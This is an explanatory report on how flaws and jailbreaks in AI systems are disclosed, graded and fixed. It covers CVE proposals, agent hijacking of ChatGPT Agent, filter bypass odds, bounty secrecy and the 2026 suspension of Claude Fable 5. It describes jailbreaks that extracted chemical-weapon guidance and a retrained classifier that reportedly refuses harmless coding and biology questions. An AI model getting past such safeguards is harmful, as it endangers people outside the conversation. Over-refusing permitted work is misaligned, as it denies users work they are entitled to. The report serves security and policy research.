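Spring and colleagues, of CERT/CC and its parent institute, considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers, the catalog numbers that software flaws get. They started with a weakness in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps. An attacker who can choose the input can make such a classifier give a wrong answer.

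Several parts of the CVE process did not fit a flaw in gradient descent. The process expects a vendor to be responsible for the repair, but nobody owns gradient descent. The severity score was the maximum, 10.0, because analysts must assume a reasonable worst case and the same method might train a system that steers a car. Since no secure way of using the method was known, the rules called for a single CVE number covering every affected product. Several CERT/CC analysts disagreed and thought the flaw was a general type of weakness, partly because many organizations require their staff to fix every numbered vulnerability promptly, and this one had no patch to install.

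The researchers then imagined assigning vulnerability numbers to particular trained models. Their example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that kept two image-recognition models from detecting the person wearing it. This worked better because an advisory could recommend something specific, such as infrared cameras or a rule about uniforms. But these measures change the model's surroundings and leave the model as easy to fool as before. Every trained model of the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defenses, so every released system would have had at least one unresolved vulnerability number for an unknown length of time.

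Spring and colleagues made no recommendation for or against numbering model flaws, though they thought the exercise would at least get security staff and machine-learning researchers talking. Their examples came from image recognition, before chatbots were in wide use, but it is still unclear what numbering a flaw would commit anyone to do. In March 2026, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network were still asking for a CVE-like database for AI in filings to NIST, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

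### A flaw that behaved like a software bug

Some flaws in AI products fit the older procedure well. In July 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing center for AI, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI described the case in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers found two vulnerabilities but at first thought that other protections prevented anyone from exploiting them. They then combined the two with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an agent to follow instructions that its user never gave.

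This combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI immediately told OpenAI, which deployed fixes within one business day. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration but gives no details, so the figures come from OpenAI's account.

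OpenAI calls the two vulnerabilities "traditional", which suggests that they were in the ordinary software around the model. The company hasn't explained what it changed, but it most likely finished in a day by correcting that software. Because the attack needed every step to work, closing the software holes would stop it even if the model remained just as easy to hijack. OpenAI also runs the product on its own servers, which helped because it didn't have to wait for customers to install anything.

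Hijacking by itself has not had a one-day fix. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a process closer to maintenance than to repair. An automated system keeps searching for new ways to attack the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and the company patches what it finds.

Jailbreak reports can describe both kinds of problem. Over several months in 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. Some exposed configuration errors that let content in or out without triggering moderation. A company can fix such errors permanently. OpenAI responded to other reports by training its classifiers further. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes Anthropic's similar experience with government testers. Anthropic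 patched several weaknesses in its classifiers, but it restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak, because patching that jailbreak alone would have left the underlying problem in place.

### Why a better filter still lets something through

A classifier learns from examples to score each request, rather than checking it against a list of forbidden sentences, and blocks requests that score above a cutoff. The cutoff is only an estimate of the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, so some harmful ones will get through. The company can lower the cutoff to block more of them, but it will then refuse more innocent users. CNAS concludes that every model is vulnerable in principle, although good defenses can make the remaining gaps very hard to find.

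An invented example shows why a small error rate matters. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful attempts, and suppose each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 0.99^100, which is about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If the company improves the filter until it stops 99.9% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to about 10%. But an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is back to a 63% chance. A filter that is ten times better therefore forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts, which may not cost much if a computer program writes them.

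Assuming that attempts are independent can make the estimated chance of a successful attack too high or too low. A hundred rewordings of one bad idea may all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of any success is only 1%. But a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts are better than earlier ones, and a prompt that works once may work again for anyone who copies it. An average of 99% also does not show whether the filter misses a few requests on every subject or nearly all requests of one kind.

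The calculation also leaves out the company's ability to notice failed attempts. By the end of AISI's work with OpenAI, finding a universal jailbreak set off a large number of moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but it would probably have banned an ordinary user long before the hundredth attempt. Getting past the filter also doesn't guarantee a useful answer, since some jailbroken replies sound cooperative but contain little that would help an attacker.

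### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

If some errors will always remain, somebody has to decide which of them call for action. Cattell and colleagues designed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for this purpose. They drop the word "vulnerability" because, in the CVE definition they cite, it means a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. In plain terms, an attacker reads secret data, alters it or knocks a system offline. A chatbot that treats one group of people worse than another may do none of these things, and no attacker need be involved. They judge a "flaw" against the model's stated intent and scope instead, so the procedure starts with getting the developer to state them:

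1. The developer publishes an extended model card, a document setting out what the system is for, how well it should perform and what its known limits are.
2. A user who finds a problem submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the card.
3. The developer checks that the samples support the claim and that the problem is within scope. It may reject the report as statistically unsound, for instance because the user picked a few bad answers out of thousands.
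4. The user can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data from the developer before it decides.
5. The system stores the samples from an accepted report and reruns them at intervals, in case the flaw comes back in a later version.

A flaw can therefore be officially recognized before anyone knows how to repair it, which suits machine learning better than a process built around a patch date. The last step also matters because when a company updates a model every few weeks, any update could undo an earlier repair.

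The list of known limits is the weak point, because Cattell and colleagues would let a developer exclude any problem that it has no intention or ability to resolve within the next year. One of their sample statements describes a language model with no protections and declares prompt injection out of scope. This warns customers honestly, but it removes the hardest flaws from the procedure, and outsiders most need to track those. When a frontier developer has promised that its model will not help with weapons, the card would at least make a jailbreak on that subject reportable.

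### Google's position and the reply

Google pays researchers for attacks on its AI products that alter a victim's data, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters, but not for jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying, "We don't believe a Vulnerability Reward Program is the right format". In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google security executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) ask users to report harmful content through the feedback buttons inside each product instead, because these record the model version and context, which Google's safety teams use to diagnose the behavior and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". This is why Google says such issues need long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts.

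Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They also tried Google's feedback tools and found no way to describe a method of attack, only a single bad answer.

The best evidence for their reply comes from an experiment partly carried out at Anthropic. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that no safeguard will resist every attack and tested how well a company could do by reacting quickly. They used six known types of jailbreak and three language models, each with a filter that checked incoming requests. The filter's makers could see only one successful example of each type. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations on each type, and the researchers trained the filter on these and on harmless requests.

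The retrained filter cut the success rate of the same types of attack by 99.6% on average, and that of altered versions it had not seen by 93.6%. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Generating more variations helped a great deal, but using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

These are large effects, but the conditions were favorable. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and two of them were small. The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody studied the retrained filter to look for a way around it. They also assumed that the company could recognize a successful jailbreak afterward, which is difficult if the attacker makes the conversation look ordinary. Even after a 93.6% reduction, an altered attack that used to work half the time would still work about 3% of the time, and a patient attacker can try more than once. Peng and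 colleagues say that the value of the approach depends on how misuse actually happens. Fast reaction works well against a fraudster who needs thousands of answers, but poorly when a single answer is enough to do the damage.

Google and its critics are partly talking about different repairs. Training a whole model to behave better is slow, as Google says, but training a filter on a reported attack can be fast. A company that hosts its own model can add the filter first, so the slowness of retraining is a weak reason for having no proper channel for reports. It is a better reason to doubt that the problem will be over when an embargo ends. Publishing a jailbreak gives attackers a starting point for new variations, and the experiment did not test what happens after publication.

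### What testers found in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a new version of Anthropic's classifiers, which the company had outside groups attack, including AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI. A check on the model's internal activity that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds only about 1% to computing costs and refuses far fewer harmless requests than its predecessor. By January 2026, testers had made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones.

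Attack methods then improved. AISI developed a stronger automated method in February. CNAS recounts that AISI needed six hours in April to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it broke the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer agent tasks. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that research by one of them had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. The figures of 1,700 hours and six hours are only roughly comparable, because the systems differed and government testers often get access and information that a criminal would not have.

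Older attacks seem to be getting less effective. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell as the models got newer. Small models sometimes resisted attacks better than large ones, but only because they could not follow the attacks' complicated instructions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), published in October, still describes safety-trained models as vulnerable.

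These results fit together if companies are fairly good at blocking attacks they know about but much worse at preventing new ones. That would support Barton-Cooper and Gleave on the value of reporting, since a company can only block attacks it has heard of. It would also mean that a reported jailbreak is usually followed by others like it.

### Embargoes and the missing data

Embargoes are getting harder to maintain in ordinary software too. An independent researcher recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave see as a reminder of what happens when vendors overreach with legal threats or break good-faith commitments. An embargo on a jailbreak also depends on goodwill between researcher and vendor, and it may expire with only a partial mitigation in place.

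Better data could settle much of the disagreement about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed clearinghouse to publish how often people find jailbreaks, how serious they are and how long each company takes to fix them. They say neither policymakers nor the public can currently see how quickly companies respond. The figures would have to include open reports, because an average over closed reports would make a company look fast even if it never fixed the hard ones. They would also have to distinguish fixes that retrain the model from those that add a classifier or change the system prompt.

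How quickly a company fixes a flaw matters, but whether the flaw comes back may matter more. To check, someone outside the company would need to rerun each reported jailbreak, along with fresh variations, one month and six months after the fix and again after each new version of the model. One refusal is weak evidence that a fix works, so each test needs many attempts. If 300 independent attempts at the same attack all fail, the tester can be about 95% confident that it works less than 1% of the time. This testing is hard for outsiders today because companies often update hosted models without telling users which version they have.

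If most jailbreaks were fixed within the 45 days CERT/CC allows and variations on them stayed blocked, the software procedure would work nearly as well for them as it did for the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. If fixes came quickly but variations kept succeeding, private reporting would still be worthwhile, but publishing the full method on a fixed date would be hard to defend. If fixes regularly took many months, that would support Google's view of the work involved, and users would be exposed throughout.

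## Can outsiders test models and report what they find?

Government institutes and contractors test frontier models by arrangement with developers. Independent researchers, however, need permission to attack a model and somewhere to report the results, and both are harder to get than in ordinary software security.

### Which reports AI companies accept

Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They chose the vendors from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner and followed changes in the policies up to August 2025. Of the vendors, 36% had no reporting channel, not even an email address for security problems. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest gave little more than a contact address.

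Companies that supply models did better than average. Only 8% of them had no channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws in their policies, compared with 18% of all vendors. But a company with a channel may still not accept the flaw a researcher has found. The table shows how often the policies listed some common types of AI flaw as eligible or ineligible.

| Type of flaw | Eligible | Ineligible |
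|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's authority | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept reports of an AI flaw when it violates a familiar security goal, such as keeping each customer's data separate, or when it threatens their own intellectual property. The pattern is clear, although only 11 policies took a position on jailbreaks. Low rewards don't seem to be the main obstacle. Of 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

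Some vendors said they excluded flaws because the behavior was expected, had no measurable effect on security or could not be reproduced consistently. Google excluded jailbreaks partly by arguing that they affect only the user's own session. This makes sense if the result is a rude answer, but if a user obtains instructions for a weapon, the likely victims are people outside the session.

Many policies do not mention AI, but the companies may still act on reports of AI flaws. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code, although its policy did not mention such flaws. But researchers can't know in advance how such a company will respond. The gap in coverage is wider for harmful content. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of vendors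 accepted reports about them. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of problems that make good stories.

Reporting options at the largest developers were still poor a year later. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs.

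### Twelve forms with different questions

A researcher who finds a channel may still have to report through several. *FLARE-AI* compares 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases, and draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organizations in mid-2025. Many AI researchers did not know these systems existed. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's vulnerability form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. Nine have a way to make reports public, and eight have some process for sharing them with other organizations. However, *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

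The number of required fields ranges from four on OpenAI's bug bounty form to as many as 20 on the form from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Researchers told the FLARE-AI team that long forms discourage reporting, while recipients of reports wanted more detail. Developers need to know the model's version and whether the reporter reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask whether the flaw is already public, which recipients consider critical for deciding what to handle first.

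Reporting child sexual abuse material is especially risky because possessing or submitting the evidence can be a crime. Only the AI Incident Database gave people filing reports guidance on this.

### How one report could reach several developers

The FLARE-AI team built an open-source reporting tool to deal with these problems. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets chatbots from three companies to help with an attack on a hospital's network. This example is invented, but it follows the steps of the actual tool:

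1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and brings up directions to the proper authorities. The other answers determine which questions come next.
2. The researcher names the three models and describes the flaw. Six fields are required, and a reporter who wants to give more detail can fill in up to 30.
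3. The tool produces a report in a standard format that other organizations' software can read. By default it keeps no copy, so the researcher could download the report and send it personally.
4. The tool suggests recipients based on the answers, such as the three developers, CERT/CC and public incident databases. The researcher would be wise to leave out the public databases until the companies have responded.
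5. CERT/CC receives the report through VINCE, its platform for handling vulnerability cases. Its staff and a related AI security team review it and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.
6. CERT/CC can issue a CVE number and a public note so that companies and users who depend on the models learn of the flaw.

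The fifth step adds the most, because someone checks for affected companies the researcher did not think of. A company that built a medical assistant on one of the three models might otherwise never hear about the jailbreak.

FLARE-AI can't make a developer act on a report, and sending an unfixed jailbreak to more people makes a leak more likely. It is too early to say whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up repairs, and its creators list both questions as future work. The largest developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can also share information about flaws under an agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

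### Permission to test

Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks a company's terms of service, so the company may close the researcher's account or even sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarized existing images. Suspended researchers can lose hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. The paper omits the details of most other cases to protect the people involved, and it doesn't measure how often suspensions happen.

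They asked companies to make two promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their testing as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no claim for bypassing technical protections, and waive any terms of service that prohibit the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

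The second promise, a technical safe harbor, would protect the researcher's account, because a promise not to sue is little use to someone who has lost access to the model. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, and it would offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

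One objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what the person did, judged afterward, so anyone who misused a jailbreak would lose it. This answer works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a company may have to decide within minutes whether to block someone. They therefore suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. This would be practical, but it would favor people with institutional backing, which many skilled jailbreakers lack.

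In 2024, Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith, so researchers could not rely on the companies' promises of protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some model safety research after seeing a draft of the safe-harbor proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbors. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarizes the proposal's review of seven major developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection.

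Protective clauses have since become common in written policies. Piao, Li and Woods found that by August 2025, 67% of the vendor policies that mentioned AI flaws included some kind of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the other policies. HackerOne, which hosts bounty programs for many companies, has published a standard safe-harbor text. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company that excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure program may also leave the people who test for them unprotected. One exception is Anthropic's recent program, which accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 from anyone and doesn't require a secrecy agreement.

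A company's promise not to sue researchers does not protect them from criminal charges. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but it defines such research in terms of security flaws, so studying a model's biased or otherwise harmful answers may not qualify. Longpre and colleagues want governments to fill this gap with clear guidelines and, where necessary, new laws.

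### The request for a copyright exemption

Some researchers tried to get legal protection through copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers exemptions, and one already covers good-faith security research. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another that would cover research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported the petition and asked the Office to extend the proposed exemption to research into other harmful output.

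Supporters of the exemption argued that account requirements, usage limits and safety filters can work as technical locks, and that jailbreaking bypasses them. Opponents, including the organizations behind copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, replied that the exemption might cover any device containing AI, and that contracts were the real obstacle to the research.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights accepted that outside research on AI models was important and probably did not infringe copyright. But she concluded that the testing was unlikely to involve section 1201. The researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, and an exemption from section 1201 would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

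Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had supported an exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, still followed the Register's advice in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the denial was not a judgment on the research itself.

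The denial was a limited setback, because researchers don't need an exemption from a law that does not cover their work. But a court could disagree with the Office about what the law covers, and companies sometimes describe testing as an attack. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round and sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, with the first comments due on December 7, 2026 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). It plans to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have challenged, so the exemption for security research will probably remain. A new exemption for AI research would remove one legal worry but leave account bans and contract terms in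 place.

### Secrecy and grading in bounty programs

OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted into a company's program and sign a secrecy agreement. Anthropic's terms prohibit participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, "even resolved ones", while OpenAI's agreement covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Neither secrecy requirement has an end date, unlike an embargo on disclosing a software vulnerability.

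Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote these terms, say it is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Researchers who refuse to sign the agreement have no safe private channel for reporting this kind of jailbreak, and many publish their findings on X instead. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organization what is wrong with it.

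The companies have a good reason for secrecy. A published jailbreak for weapons information works at once for anyone who can use the model, whereas an attacker who reads about a software flaw must still find a vulnerable computer and break into it. Fixing the jailbreak later doesn't take back the instructions that people have already obtained. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons. Keeping a method secret may be reasonable even after the company has blocked it, because the same idea could inspire a new variation or work on another company's model.

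This argument justifies hiding the prompt and the harmful answer, but not the fact that someone broke the safeguards or how long the company took to respond. It is also a poor reason to stop researchers from privately warning a government or another developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful output secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected companies. These terms seem to fit the danger better than permanent silence or the software industry's custom of publishing technical details. Someone would still have to decide how much detail is safe to disclose, and the company should not decide alone because it has a reputation to protect.

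Companies also grade the reports they receive, often by unpublished criteria, so a researcher can't tell beforehand whether weeks of work will qualify for a reward, or check afterward whether a rejection was fair. Companies want to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to grade reports low. Established testers face a milder version of this problem. Gleave says that the developers FAR.AI works with listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Companies can publish grading criteria, as Microsoft does with its table of severity ratings for common types of AI vulnerability.

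### An unanswered report and the fear of liability

xAI's bounty program excluded problems with its models and directed people to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of several harmful answers. They included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

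This is one case, described by the person who sent the report, and xAI may have acted on the report without telling him. But a researcher who gets no answer can't know whether the company has fixed the flaw or even read the report. According to Piao, Li and Woods, 65% of the vendor policies that mention AI flaws do include a commitment on how quickly the company will respond.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. If a company records that its model is dangerous and someone later gets hurt, the record could help the victim prove negligence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that this could discourage developers from documenting risks. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favor of a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from frontier AI, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite as a sign that companies take liability seriously. OpenAI later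 backed away from the bill.

The testimony shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but not that any company ignored a report to avoid it. Ignoring outsiders' reports would be legally risky, because the reporter keeps a dated copy that could later prove the company was warned and did nothing. The argument is more convincing for a company's own tests. If its staff never look for a flaw or never write it down, there may be no record for a victim to find.

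### What outside testers cannot reach

Better reporting channels and legal protection help only with models that outsiders can use. Longpre and colleagues limited their proposal to publicly released systems. If a company uses a model only internally, for example to write its own software, independent researchers cannot prompt it. Contractors can test a model before release, as FAR.AI does for several developers, but the company chooses them and decides what they may see and publish.

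Outsiders also see little of how a public model works. When a chatbot refuses a request, a tester often can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the answer. The company may also change the model during a study. Academics told the FLARE-AI team that people who report flaws may be unable to tell whether a flaw comes from the training data or the system prompt. Open-weight models avoid many of these problems because researchers can run a fixed copy without an account, but a result from a downloaded model may not apply to a hosted one with its own classifiers.

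Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, unlike most posts on a social network, so an outside researcher can show that a jailbreak works but may be unable to find out whether anyone has used it to cause harm. For a hosted model, much of the evidence is in the company's logs.

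## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was. They had no common scale to settle the disagreement, and two of the world's most capable models went offline for almost three weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 was the public version, and its classifiers redirected most requests for that kind of work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive security work.

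Within days, researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to restrict the model, and President Trump approved, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

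At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He was using export controls, which restrict the technology US companies may send abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil can also count as an export. Anthropic needed a license before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said the order covered even its own foreign employees, in a statement reposted by the programmer Willison (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

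The government eased the controls in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier aimed at the behavior described in Amazon's report.

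### Two accounts of one jailbreak

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. In a post on X, he said the jailbreak had come from a "highly credible" tester whom both sides trusted, The Hacker News reported. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after he refused. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would make the case far more serious, but it was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*.

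Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already public vulnerabilities, and it said other available models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

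Anthropic is the only source for these comparisons and for the statement that the government's testing center, CAISI, tried both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has some outside support from Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty pioneer, who told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that officials had reacted far more strongly than Amazon's findings justified. However, Anthropic had shown her the report, so she could judge Amazon's findings but not anything else officials may have known.

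Anthropic says the jailbreak reached only routine defensive work that its classifiers block out of caution. But after the model's return, Anthropic published a list of permitted and restricted uses that classes exploit development as a high-risk activity Fable 5 should refuse. The demonstration may deserve a low grade because Haiku 4.5 can also write it, but the classifier seems to have missed something Anthropic wanted it to catch.

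The government's documents do little to settle the question. In his June 12 letter, Lutnick gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he invoked a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals and didn't explain which of those uses the models made possible. In his June 26 letter, he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the danger of technology reaching the wrong hands) and that appropriate safeguards were in place.

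By then, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked for the underlying technical evaluations. They also asked, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), whether the department had held other models to the same standard and whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, gave a House committee a partial answer. He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he said another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for assessing such risks.

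Both sides therefore appeal to CAISI. It may have judged the safeguards strong but the remaining risk too high, and outsiders would need its test results to know whether it did.

### How a software disclosure would have gone

| Step | Typical case at CERT/CC | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First report | The finder tells the vendor, and a coordinator helps if they fall out | Senior officials knew within three days; it is unclear when Anthropic received the details |
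| Embargo | Usually 45 days, with a publication date set in advance | No agreed period on record; the order came three days after release |
| Judging severity | Analysts apply a published formula | The Commerce Department decided, by criteria it did not publish |
| Protection before a fix | Users may get a workaround, such as turning off one feature | Anthropic withdrew both models |
| Closing the case | The vendor and coordinator publish advisories | Anthropic published its own account |

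A 45-day embargo might have been wrong here. CERT/CC itself moves faster when attackers are already using a flaw, and officials may have believed this was happening. But even an urgent software case usually leaves room for a partial remedy. CNAS, the Washington think tank, lists several steps a developer can take before the last one, cutting off the public. It can block that jailbreak, correct its safeguards more broadly or limit access to people whose identity it has verified.

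Anthropic can also adjust how cautious its classifiers are, so it could probably have sent nearly all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while it trained a better classifier. People who used Fable 5 for other work would hardly have noticed. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to act, the company shares the blame for skipping these steps. The government also made them harder by choosing a license requirement that covered each model as a whole, however narrow the flaw. It isn't clear that the requirement was lawful. A lawsuit filed on June 23 disputes that letting someone send prompts to a model counts as exporting it.

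### What the fix cost

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this technique, not variations on it, which matter because a company cannot patch a safeguard the way it patches code. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says CAISI verified the figure, but Anthropic's post reports only general praise from CAISI.

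The change also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic quantified the benefit but not the increase in refusals. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from a publisher whose founder sits on Amazon's board, reports that some users complained the model now blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. The writer at Resilient Cyber triggered the classifier while using Fable 5 to look up research on jailbreaks. These reports are anecdotal. To show that it struck a good balance, Anthropic could publish the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmless tasks before and after the change.

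The suspension also hurt defenders. Organizations that had been using Mythos 5 to find vulnerabilities in their own software lost access to it for at least two weeks.

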